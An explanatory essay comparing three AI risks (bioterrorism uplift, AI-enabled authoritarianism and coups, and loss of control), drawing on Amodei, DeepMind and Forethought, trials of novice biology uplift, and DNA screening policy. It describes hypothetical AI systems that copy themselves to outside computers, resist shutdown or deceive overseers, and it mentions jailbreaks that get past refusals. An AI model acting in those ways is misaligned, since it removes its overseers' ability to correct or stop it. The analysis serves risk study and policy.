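# Bioweapons misuse, AI-enabled authoritarianism and loss of control as separate priorities in AI policy

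## The three risks and how they are told apart

People who worry about catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) usually have one of three dangers in mind. Terrorists might use AI systems to make a biological weapon. A small group might use them to take power, or a government might use them to put its power beyond challenge. Or the systems might act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people might be unable to stop them. All three dangers involve the same general-purpose technology, but policymakers mostly treat them as separate problems, with separate experts, rules and remedies.

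An AI model is a computer program that developers train by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until it performs well on a vast body of text and other data. Nobody writes its behaviour line by line, so nobody can fully predict it. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, work mainly with text. Companies now also run them as agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a briefing for a conference that Britain hosted that November, also defines the term relative to other models, so which models count as frontier changes as models improve.

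Developers who keep a model on their own computers and sell access to it can filter its inputs and outputs, decide who may use it, and train it to refuse dangerous requests. They give up most of these safeguards when they release an open-weight model, since anyone can download, run and modify its parameters.

### Who intends the harm, and does the AI obey?

Misuse means that a person intentionally causes harm with an AI system that does what they ask. Two of the three risks are forms of misuse. The first is misuse for mass destruction, where the person wants to kill on a large scale and biological weapons are the main worry. The second is misuse for seizing power, where the person wants to rule. It includes AI-enabled authoritarianism, in which a government or ruling group uses AI to repress its population, remove checks on its power or dominate other countries. It also includes the AI-enabled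 coup, in which a small group seizes power illegitimately by relying on AI systems instead of human supporters.

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot stop or correct the systems. Researchers usually expect the cause to be misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. Misalignment alone is much more ordinary. A chatbot that flatters its users when its developers wanted candour is misaligned, but the developers can retrain it or switch it off.

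The risks can mostly be told apart by who intends the harm and whether the AI obeys. In misuse, a person intends the harm and the AI obeys, whereas in loss of control the AI does not obey and no one need intend anything bad.

A claim that a model is obedient has to specify whom it obeys. A model that refuses a terrorist's request disobeys the terrorist and obeys its developer. Misuse happens when the model obeys someone who means harm. The developer may never have trained the model to refuse, or the person may have found a prompt that gets past the training (a "jailbreak"). The person may also be the developer, or someone who commands the developer.

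A single frontier model could pose all three risks if it can guide complicated laboratory work, read millions of messages a day and run long projects unsupervised. A terrorist who gets past its safeguards and has it coach him through making a pathogen is misusing it for mass destruction. A head of state who runs many copies of it in a government data centre to list citizens who seem disloyal is misusing it to seize power. The head of state needs no jailbreak, because government engineers decide what the model refuses. Loss of control can happen without anyone giving a harmful order. For example, a company could assign the model an ordinary engineering project, during which the model copies itself to outside computers and blocks every attempt to shut it down. Making the model perfectly obedient to whoever runs it would prevent loss of control but neither kind of misuse.

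Loss of control, the third risk, does not require an AI that intends harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) rates six catastrophic risks on seven scales, including intent, and marks intent as "variable" for a sudden loss of control. The system only has to be competent enough to make and carry out plans that end in catastrophe.

*Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, a UK government discussion paper for the 2023 summit, describes two routes to loss of control. In the first, AI systems actively increase their own influence at human expense, which requires both a disposition to do so and the ability to overcome countermeasures. In the second, people hand over one decision after another because the systems are cheaper or better, until taking the decisions back becomes too difficult. This can happen without any system rebelling. The routes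 can also combine, since a system that already runs a good deal can more easily gain further influence. The paper notes that experts disagree sharply about the risk, and many think loss of control is very unlikely.

### From accidents to loss of control

In 2019, people usually divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, accepted both categories but argued that they were incomplete. They used "accidents" to mean harm from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misunderstands its surroundings. They added a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes the incentives of everyone around it, even when the technology works and nobody abuses it.

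Their essay is still useful because it distinguishes the perspectives by what policy should change under each. Someone who sees misuse thinks of a malicious individual and asks how to change that person's motives, incentives or access. Someone who sees an accident thinks of an engineer who could have been more patient, competent or cautious. On the structural view, changing any one person's behaviour would in many situations barely affect the risk, so policy has to change the environment.

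Their best illustration is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

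Loss of control has no obvious place in this scheme. It resembles an accident in that no person wants the outcome, yet a car that misreads the road does not resist correction. Later authors therefore broke the accident category up. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, proposed four sources of catastrophe, each with its own type of cause:

- malicious use, where the cause is intentional;
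- an AI race, in which competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems (structural);
- organizational risks, such as a leaked model or a weak safety culture (accidental);
- rogue AIs, meaning the difficulty of controlling agents far more intelligent than people (internal to the AI).

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), written for Google DeepMind and co-authored by Dafoe, divides the risks in a similar way. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that roughly matches skilled people across most mental work.) It keeps misuse and structural risks but splits accidents into mistakes and misalignment, according to what the system knows. An agent that runs a power grid makes a mistake if it burns out a transmission line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance. An agent that gives its overseers a convincing answer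 it knows to be wrong is misaligned, at least in the paper's broad sense of "know".

Shah and colleagues sort risks this way because the risks call for different defences. A developer tries to keep dangerous capabilities from hostile users by securing the model's weights, limiting access and monitoring for abuse. To guard against a hostile AI, the developer tries to train the hostility out and, in case that fails, treats the model as an untrusted insider. Shah and colleagues do not claim that the areas are exclusive, and a scenario can need both sets of defences.

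### Where the seizure of power goes

These schemes classify bioterrorism and loss of control in roughly the same way, but they differ much more on AI-enabled authoritarianism. Hendrycks and colleagues group it with bioterrorism. Their chapter on malicious use covers bioterrorism, propaganda, censorship and mass surveillance, because somebody intends each of these.

The 2023 AI Safety Summit nearly left out AI-enabled authoritarianism. The UK government chose two categories of risk for the meeting, misuse and loss of control, and spoke of combating misuse "by non-state actors", which excludes heads of state. According to the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), ministers and experts discussed biological and cyber attacks at one roundtable on the first day and loss of control at another. Threats to democracy and human rights came up at a separate roundtable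 on the integration of AI into society, together with election disruption and global inequality.

Diplomacy may explain part of this. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary for the think tank CSIS, Michael Frank noted that the delegates also discussed cyberattacks only by non-state actors, although China was a central concern for Washington. He thought a dispute between rivals would not have fit with Britain's efforts to include China. He was writing about cybersecurity, but the point seems to apply at least as well to state repression.

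The gap extends beyond one summit. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* summarises the International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of experts, under three headings, none of them specifically about rulers: malicious use, which includes biological and chemical risks; malfunctions, which include loss of control; and systemic risks, such as effects on labour markets and human autonomy.

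The DeepMind definitions don't cover a government that builds its own AI system and uses it against its citizens as planned. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user causing harm "against the intent of the developer", but here the government is the developer and intends the harm. The case isn't a structural risk under their definition either, because a change in one ruler's conduct would have prevented it. A definition based only on who gives the orders and whether the AI follows them would cover this case.

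In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the seizure of power its own heading. He asks the reader to imagine that a country of 50 million people appears in about 2027. Each of them is far more capable than any Nobel laureate or statesman, and they think ten times as fast as anyone else. The people represent copies of a "powerful AI" running in a data centre. Amodei expects such a system within a few years, though he acknowledges that this is uncertain. He asks what a national security adviser faced with this country should worry about.

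He lists five risks, and which one applies depends largely on who directs the country. If it directs itself, its own goals might be hostile. He calls this autonomy risk, and it is the loss-of-control worry. If the inhabitants instead follow instructions, as mercenaries do, terrorists might hire a few of them. A dictator or rogue company that built and owns the whole country might use it to dominate the world. Even a country that threatens nobody could put much of the world out of work by trading with it, and the speed of the changes it causes could be destabilising.

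Amodei groups the first three together as security risks. He separates them by asking the reader, before he discusses terrorists, to suppose that the autonomy problem has been solved and the AI systems do as they are told. This keeps the argument clear, but it treats obedience as all or nothing. A real model may obey in most circumstances and not in others, as Amodei says of today's models.

### Many weak actors and a few strong ones

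The questions about intent and obedience cannot distinguish the terrorist from the dictator, because the answers are the same for both. Chin's scales have a similar problem, since they give AI-enabled surveillance by an authoritarian regime much the same profile as a chemical or biological attack. Chin discusses this surveillance in a short note in the chapter on such attacks, and comments that the pathways to harm are very different.

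The people involved differ in who they are and what they lack. The terrorist lacks skill. Amodei reasons that a catastrophic attack takes both motive and ability, which one person seldom has. Somebody able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a great deal to lose. Exceptions such as Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001, are rare. An AI system that could guide an average person through the work, correcting errors over weeks or months, would give the ability to people who so far have had only the motive. Amodei admits that many of them may not have the patience for it, but he does not want to rely on that, since one person with enough patience could carry out an attack.

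A ruler already has skilled people, but he cannot count on all of them to obey. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and a secret police force needs thousands of officers to read mail and make arrests. Amodei thinks the need for people to carry out orders is one limit on how repressive today's autocracies can be, and that AI could remove it. Uplift, the usual measure of misuse risk, is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available tools, such as an internet search. It works well for assessing the risk from terrorists but rather poorly for rulers, because much of what a ruler gains from AI is freedom from having to persuade anyone.

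Bioweapons misuse and AI-enabled authoritarianism also differ in how the risk depends on the number of people involved. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the training and access to create new pathogens, and they treat the risk of an engineered pandemic as proportional to that number, which AI assistants could multiply. For a seizure of power, the fear is instead that fewer people will need to cooperate. Amodei describes this as too few "fingers on the button", meaning that a handful of people, or one, could run an army of drones without anyone else's consent.

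This is a tendency, with exceptions on both sides. Fifteen countries are known to have had biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, and it was a cult, Aum Shinrikyo, rather than a disturbed loner that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The strong actors also include democracies and companies. Amodei puts the Chinese Communist Party first among those he fears, followed by democracies with advanced AI, whose safeguards against using the army or the intelligence services on their own citizens may fail when so few people are needed to do the work. He then lists other undemocratic states that host large data centres, and finally AI companies, including his own. A company has the models, the expertise and daily contact with millions of users, though it lacks the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

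## Biological weapons: the path to an attack and the measures that block it

The worry that terrorists will use AI to make biological weapons rests on a short argument:

1. Few people have both the motive and the ability to carry out a biological attack that kills on a large scale.
2. AI systems can supply the ability.
3. The number of possible attackers therefore grows, and the chance of an attack grows with it.

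Researchers have tested the second premise by experiment. The first and third depend on how would-be killers behave, and there is much less evidence about that.

### Motive and ability

Even the rare attackers with both motive and skill have not caused an epidemic. The 2001 anthrax letters and the Tokyo nerve gas attack killed people, but neither used an agent that spreads from person to person. Amodei argues that even these attackers were unable to make or obtain one. He adds that the materials have become easier to get, but that the work still takes enormous expertise.

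The expected number of attacks in a year is roughly the number of people able to carry one out, times the share of them who try, times their chance of success. If AI doubled the number of able people, and the newcomers were as likely to try as today's virologists, the expected number of attacks would double. Amodei expects the share who try to rise too, because AI would let people skip the years of training that screen out most of those who want to kill strangers.

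The objection he takes most seriously is that few people may want to use capable models to make biological weapons. A contagious agent may well infect the person who releases it, is hard to aim at a chosen enemy, and has little appeal for someone with military-style fantasies. Developing one also takes patience.

Amodei replies that this is weak protection. Motives change, and ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers have put great effort into attacks. Advances in biology may also let attackers target people of a particular ancestry, which would add a motive. He would bet against an immediate attack once one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk over several years and millions of users. His reply is a good reason for precaution when one successful attack could kill millions, but it doesn't show what share of people would try, which is the least certain number in the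 calculation.

### How much ability AI adds

In 2023, sceptics said that language models gave people no information they could not find on Google. Amodei answers that this was never true of practical know-how, and that by the end of that year models were clearly adding something at some steps. The sceptics then argued that models helped only with theory. Models soon did very well on written tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, and written by one of the researchers behind a later laboratory trial.

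A high score shows that the model has the knowledge. To benefit, a novice must also get the knowledge out of the model, recognise wrong answers and carry out the work by hand. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether novices could do this. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. Both could use ordinary websites, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers (filters that detect and block dangerous content) switched off.

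The participants worked alone over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together resembled building a virus from a known genetic sequence, though the virus they tried to produce is a common research tool that does not cause disease. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and left them to work out which materials to request.

The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI therefore made no detectable difference to the outcome closest to a real attacker's goal, but with so few successes, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a commentary from the organisation that ran the trial, points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed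 the result.

The more detailed measures mostly favour AI. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that AI lowered the chance. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely.

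A common explanation for results like these is tacit knowledge, the feel for cells and instruments that people acquire by practice and cannot easily write down. Both groups did rate YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as their most helpful resource. But the models also made mistakes, such as often suggesting the wrong sequences and reagents in the task that involved joining pieces of DNA. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the other group but was no more likely to request the right ones. Over the eight weeks, its members became less confident that the models were helping, while people in the other group became more confident that a model would have helped them.

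The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND later analysed the participants' transcripts. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, they found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, which suggests that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. This makes the trial less reassuring about later models, which can make fewer mistakes even though they cannot practise on the user's behalf. If mistakes were a large part of what held the novices back, this mid-2025 result will go out of date quickly.

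The benefit looks much larger for tasks done on a computer, which require no lab work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The problems came from eight test suites, and their subjects included virology troubleshooting and the analysis of human pathogens, according to Scale AI, which published the study.

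The multiple is less impressive given how low the scores were. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, reports that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so the novices still got most answers wrong. The ratio of those rounded scores is about 3.4, so the published figure presumably involves some statistical adjustment. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices did not make full use of them. More experience with AI, or models that need less prompting, could narrow that gap.

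Developers run their own tests because their safety policies make a model's release depend on what it can do. Amodei reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic measured its models as perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The company therefore released Claude Opus 4 and several later models under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections in its Responsible Scaling Policy. By January 2026 he thought models were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could take someone with a science or engineering degree outside biology through the whole process of producing a biological weapon.

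The interval from the laboratory trial includes a doubling and ends just short of a tripling, although the two measure different things. The evidence supports the second premise in a limited form. Models had begun to help novices by mid-2025, but very few novices completed the central laboratory work with or without them.

### From ability to the risk of an epidemic

Two studies try to estimate how AI capabilities change the probability of a biological attack. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases and expert judgement to estimate the risk from a lone attacker. In its scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. The annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The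 report equates this increase to 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The annual figure therefore depends on rare but very large epidemics.

The other study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a summary of the study, gives the median specialist's baseline as 0.3% a year. The median rose to 1.5% on the assumption that models had gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

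Most participants did not expect AI to beat human experts on that test until after 2030, but it already had, as Wish Pittsburgh reported in an article on the study. So the higher estimate depends partly on something that has already happened, and it came from people who had misjudged the pace of AI. Participants also considered scenarios with safeguards in place, and *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, an overview of the results, calls the prospects for mitigation promising.

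The two studies' estimates are fairly close, at a rise of five to seven times from a very low base. Their agreement isn't independent confirmation, because both rely on expert judgement about an event with no close precedent. Both also assume the rise in capability. If the laboratory trial's finding that novices gain only modestly is correct, the conditions in GovAI's model had not been met by mid-2025.

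### Where safeguards can interrupt an attack

An attacker has to succeed at every step, so even an imperfect measure can reduce the risk. The table lists the steps in general terms.

| Step | What the attacker needs | Measures that act there |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | A wish to kill on a large scale, and the patience to pursue it | Police and intelligence work; the prospect of getting caught |
| Knowledge | A workable plan, and help when something goes wrong | Model safeguards; filtering of training data; managed access to biological design tools |
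| Materials | Genetic material and equipment | Synthesis screening; equipment licences |
| Production | Laboratory skill and time | Model safeguards, which also deny help with failed experiments; equipment licences |
| Release | A way to infect the first victims | Early detection; vaccines; protective equipment; air disinfection |

AI developers have the most influence over an attacker's access to knowledge. They train models to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic's constitution for Claude mostly sets out general principles, but it flatly prohibits help with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Because users find jailbreaks, Anthropic has also run a classifier since mid-2025 that blocks outputs related to biological weapons. Amodei says it generally holds up well even against sophisticated attempts to bypass it. The classifier accounts for close to 5% of the cost of running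 some models. Some competitors have classifiers too, but others don't, and Amodei worries that companies will drop them to save money.

Safeguards across the industry looked weaker in the computer-based study, where 89.6% of participants told Zhang that they had little difficulty getting information relevant to dangerous uses. The figure shows that a novice can learn a good deal before a safeguard stops him, but not that the models would have helped with a weapon, because much of that information also has legitimate uses. A filter strict enough to block all of it would also block students and vaccine researchers.

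Developers can act earlier by filtering the most dangerous material out of the training data. A jailbreak cannot extract knowledge that the model never acquired. The protection weakens if the user, or a search tool connected to the model, supplies the missing text. Filtering too broadly also makes the model worse at ordinary biology.

Biological design tools are specialised models that work with DNA or protein sequences, and scientists use them to design new molecules. Refusal training suits these tools badly because a sequence reveals little about what the user wants it for. Developers can instead use managed access, opening the most sensitive tools only to researchers who can show who they are and why they need them. Like most model safeguards, managed access fails once anyone can download the model's parameters.

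Most measures against intent do not involve AI models. One is deterrence, which works only if investigators can identify the source of an attack. The United States is still not fully ready to trace an attack, according to a Homeland Security Newswire summary of work by the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense.

### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists often order DNA from companies that make it chemically. Synthesis screening means that the company checks the customer and checks the order for sequences from dangerous pathogens or toxins. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a strategy from the think tank Institute for Progress, calls synthetic DNA the best available chokepoint because almost every route to an engineered pandemic pathogen passes through it, and a small number of companies and countries supply complex synthetic DNA. Screening also works whether the customer learned biology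 from a chatbot or at a university.

For two decades, screening of DNA orders in the United States was mostly voluntary. Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* why that fell short. Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, so a supplier that screens may lose business to a competitor that doesn't.

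The best-known test of the system came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) divided the sequences for the 1918 pandemic influenza virus and the toxin ricin into pieces and ordered some of the pieces from each of 38 suppliers. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, 36 of the 38 were willing to supply pieces from which someone could reconstruct the influenza sequence. The researchers said in a statement, reproduced by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, that the practices they tested dated from October 2023.

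Amodei writes that the suppliers filled an order "containing the sequence of the 1918 flu", which makes them sound more careless than they were. American rules cover intact dangerous sequences, but no law required the companies to check for pieces of those sequences. Edison and colleagues consider this gap the main problem, because even perfectly accurate screening fails if the law doesn't cover the pieces. They want the government to regulate the pieces as strictly as the pathogen.

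Twelve of the companies belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body with a common screening protocol. The consortium called the study misleading, saying that its members had screened correctly and knew the orders came from prominent MIT laboratories. This is a fair objection about customer checks, because a stranger without an institutional affiliation might have had more trouble. It is a weaker objection about sequence screening, because a supplier that receives an order for one harmless-looking piece cannot tell what its competitors have sold to the same person. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, has published a proposal for a central screening system that would look for such divided orders, along with federal licences for sensitive laboratory equipment.

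AI also makes screening harder. Most systems compare an order with a database of known threats, and Gammack warns that AI tools can redesign a dangerous sequence so that it no longer resembles those in the database but keeps its function. These systems will miss some redesigned sequences, so screeners need ways to predict what an unfamiliar sequence does.

### The American rules of November 2026

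On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, named after its science office, with a stricter framework. The 2024 version had already made screening a condition of federal research funding. In its analysis *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative identifies verification and penalties as the main additions.

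Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier has to check its customers, report suspicious orders, keep records for at least eight years and screen every order above a minimum length with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will also run mock attacks on suppliers and their screening software. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

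The same rules apply to benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory and so bypass the companies' checks. A new machine must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange machines already in laboratories. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University raises this gap in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*.

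The rules take effect in stages over 340 days and apply in full from October 2027. Drew Endy of Stanford University said the move from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt, who took part in the influenza test, welcomed the policy but thought an attacker could still split an order into short pieces and spread them among suppliers.

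The policy's largest gap is that it applies only through federal funding, so it does not cover private laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal money. The lone attacker in the argument above is unlikely to hold a federal grant. He benefits from the rules only if...

he can find a supplier that leaves private customers unchecked. Suppliers that serve both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone, but NTI notes that nothing obliges them to, and those with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost. A later president could also revise the policy.

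Two bills in Congress would close much of this gap. The Senate bill, which Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening by gene synthesis providers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a House bill and cover every supplier, whoever the buyer is. Mandatory screening has unusually wide support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter calling for it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA companies are among the signatories.

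Screening can be useful even if some suppliers do not screen. IFP estimates that about 80% of suppliers must screen before the risk falls meaningfully, provided that attackers cannot tell which ones do. The funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, according to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). Only two of the 38 suppliers in the MIT test refused the orders, though the orders were disguised, which made the test difficult. The American rules are also hard to reconcile with keeping attackers uncertain, because funded researchers must be able to find out which suppliers are certified.

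American law cannot bind a foreign supplier that sells to foreign customers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks the law may still spread screening abroad, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to meet American standards. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives.

### Defences after a release

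If an attacker gets through all of this, the remaining measures limit how far the disease spreads. They also work against natural epidemics and laboratory accidents, which is part of Gronvall's case for spending more on vaccines and hospital preparedness. She considers DNA screening necessary, but only one tool among many, because biologists can alter organisms without ordering synthetic DNA.

Early detection means noticing an outbreak before hospitals fill up. The Belfer Center's proposals include better nationwide monitoring of wastewater and airborne particles, and a system that combines those readings with genetic and clinical data. Protective equipment and air disinfection can then slow transmission before anyone has identified the pathogen. One candidate for air disinfection is far-UVC, a form of ultraviolet light that inactivates airborne microbes and appears to be safer for people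 than the light from conventional germicidal lamps. Vaccines take longer, though developers can adapt mRNA vaccines to a new virus fairly quickly.

Amodei supports all of these but expects little from them at present. A contagious agent spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require people to organise millions of others quickly. Much of the harm would come before the response, so he relies mainly on prevention, though he accepts that better technology might make defence more effective.

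### Why these measures do little about coups or misaligned systems

Most of the measures work because a biological attack has to pass through a few physical and technical bottlenecks. A seizure of power has different bottlenecks, since a coup does not require synthetic DNA and vaccines do not prevent one. A classifier that looks for text about pathogens will not block a request to rank army officers by loyalty.

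Model safeguards also depend on a trustworthy developer, so they offer little protection against a ruler or executive who controls the model. Managed access has the same limit, since officials and executives would be among the first to qualify.

These measures also fail to prevent loss of control, but for a different reason. Refusal training and classifiers aim to stop a model from helping a dangerous person, and loss of control can happen without one. The laboratory trial measured how much people gained from a model that was trying to help them, so a reassuring result would not show whether the model would resist being shut down. DNA screening could obstruct a misaligned system that tried to order a pathogen, but it would not affect one that copied itself to other computers or took over a company's network.

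Some measures against biological misuse also help with other AI risks. For both biological misuse and misaligned systems, Amodei recommends starting with laws that require companies to disclose what they find about their models' risks. Outside testers can look for both problems, and securing a model's parameters keeps them from both terrorists and hostile governments.

Amodei doubts that most international cooperation on AI will work, but he makes a partial exception for biological weapons, because dictators do not want mass bioterrorism either. The biological measures are also narrow enough that a dictator can accept DNA screening without giving up any of the tools he uses to stay in power.

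## Authoritarian rule and seizure of power: how AI helps and what limits it

Rulers depend on people who might disobey them, including soldiers, police, the officials who carry out decrees and the workers who keep the economy going. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could end this dependence by doing the work of all these people. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published the report.

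An autocracy might use AI to repress its own people or to dominate other countries, or a small group might use it to seize power inside a democracy. The obstacles differ in each case. An autocracy repressing its own people faces citizens who already have little power, while one trying to dominate other countries faces foreign armies. A group trying to seize power in a democracy has to get past courts, a legislature and soldiers loyal to the constitution.

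### Repression at home

Amodei names four tools that worry him most: fully autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice. In surveillance, for example, a state can already record a great many conversations, but it could not employ enough analysts to make sense of billions of them. A powerful AI could do that work. It could list everyone who disagrees with the government on some issue, including people who have never said so outright, and find pockets of disloyalty before they grow. Amodei thinks such surveillance would go beyond anything that exists today, even in China.

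Amodei's argument about propaganda is more speculative. Some people already form romantic attachments to chatbots or fall into delusions while talking to them. He infers that a much stronger model, after studying people for years, could talk many of them, perhaps most, into any ideology its owner chose. The examples show that models can strongly influence some users, but not that a government could use one to influence a whole population as strongly, since many people would know who controlled the model.

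Autonomous weapons would matter when surveillance and persuasion fail. A swarm of armed drones would fire on a crowd when ordered to, unless someone had built in a safeguard against it. Amodei imagines enough drones to follow every citizen.

AI could also weaken a ruler's economic reasons to look after his people. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil or minerals tend to become less accountable because they don't depend on taxing their citizens. A government that draws most of its revenue from AI companies might likewise lose little if its citizens went on strike.

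There is some evidence that AI already helps autocracies. Amodei points out that China has used AI-based surveillance to repress the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, but he does not measure how much difference the AI made. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the best-known attempt to measure such an effect, Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of Chinese government contracts for facial recognition with data on local unrest since the early 2010s. They found that local authorities bought more of the technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts then innovated more, for commercial customers as well as for the state, so repression may have helped the industry.

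The study supports the claim that AI helps an autocracy suppress protest. It provides much less evidence about whether an autocracy could do without its police, because an officer still has to arrest the protester a camera identifies. The technology it examined is also much narrower than a model that can read and interpret a population's messages.

Amodei's ranking of the actors he fears, from the Chinese Communist Party down to AI companies, mostly reflects what each already has. China is second only to the United States in AI and runs a high-tech surveillance state, parts of which it exports. Most other undemocratic countries don't build frontier models, and a government that seized the data centres on its soil could run powerful AI but not improve it. Much of what an AI company would need to do to build an autocracy is illegal for it, or would at least look very suspicious.

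### Domination of other countries

The most important tools against other states are weapons and strategic advice. Amodei calls an AI that gives such advice a "virtual Bismarck", after the Prussian statesman who unified Germany. A country with millions of AIs doing research could design better drones, build them faster and plan its diplomacy and wars more skilfully than its rivals. If the rivals had no comparable AI, he doubts they could defend themselves at all.

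One objection to fears of AI-enabled conquest is that nuclear weapons already deter it, since even a country facing an unbeatable drone army can threaten to retaliate. Amodei replies that powerful AI might find ways to detect and destroy nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or disable the satellites that warn of a launch. He doesn't claim to know whether any of this is possible, but he thinks the stakes are too high to assume it isn't. An attacker would still need to be extremely confident that such methods would work, because a single surviving submarine can destroy many cities.

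His other reply seems stronger because it does not require any of these breakthroughs. Nuclear deterrence works best against an attack that everyone can recognise, but a country might be taken over gradually, through surveillance and propaganda, with no clear moment at which a nuclear response would make sense.

Another objection is that defences will improve along with the threats. Drones can fight drones, cyberdefence can improve, and people may learn to resist propaganda. Amodei accepts this but thinks the defences will work only for countries with comparably powerful AI. He fears that one country's small lead could grow until no other country can catch up, because each generation of AI can help build the next.

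Even a stable balance of power between states would not prevent repression within them. Several autocracies with equally good AI could deter one another indefinitely while each controls its own population, as the superstates do in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Citizens have no powerful AI of their own to counter the state's.

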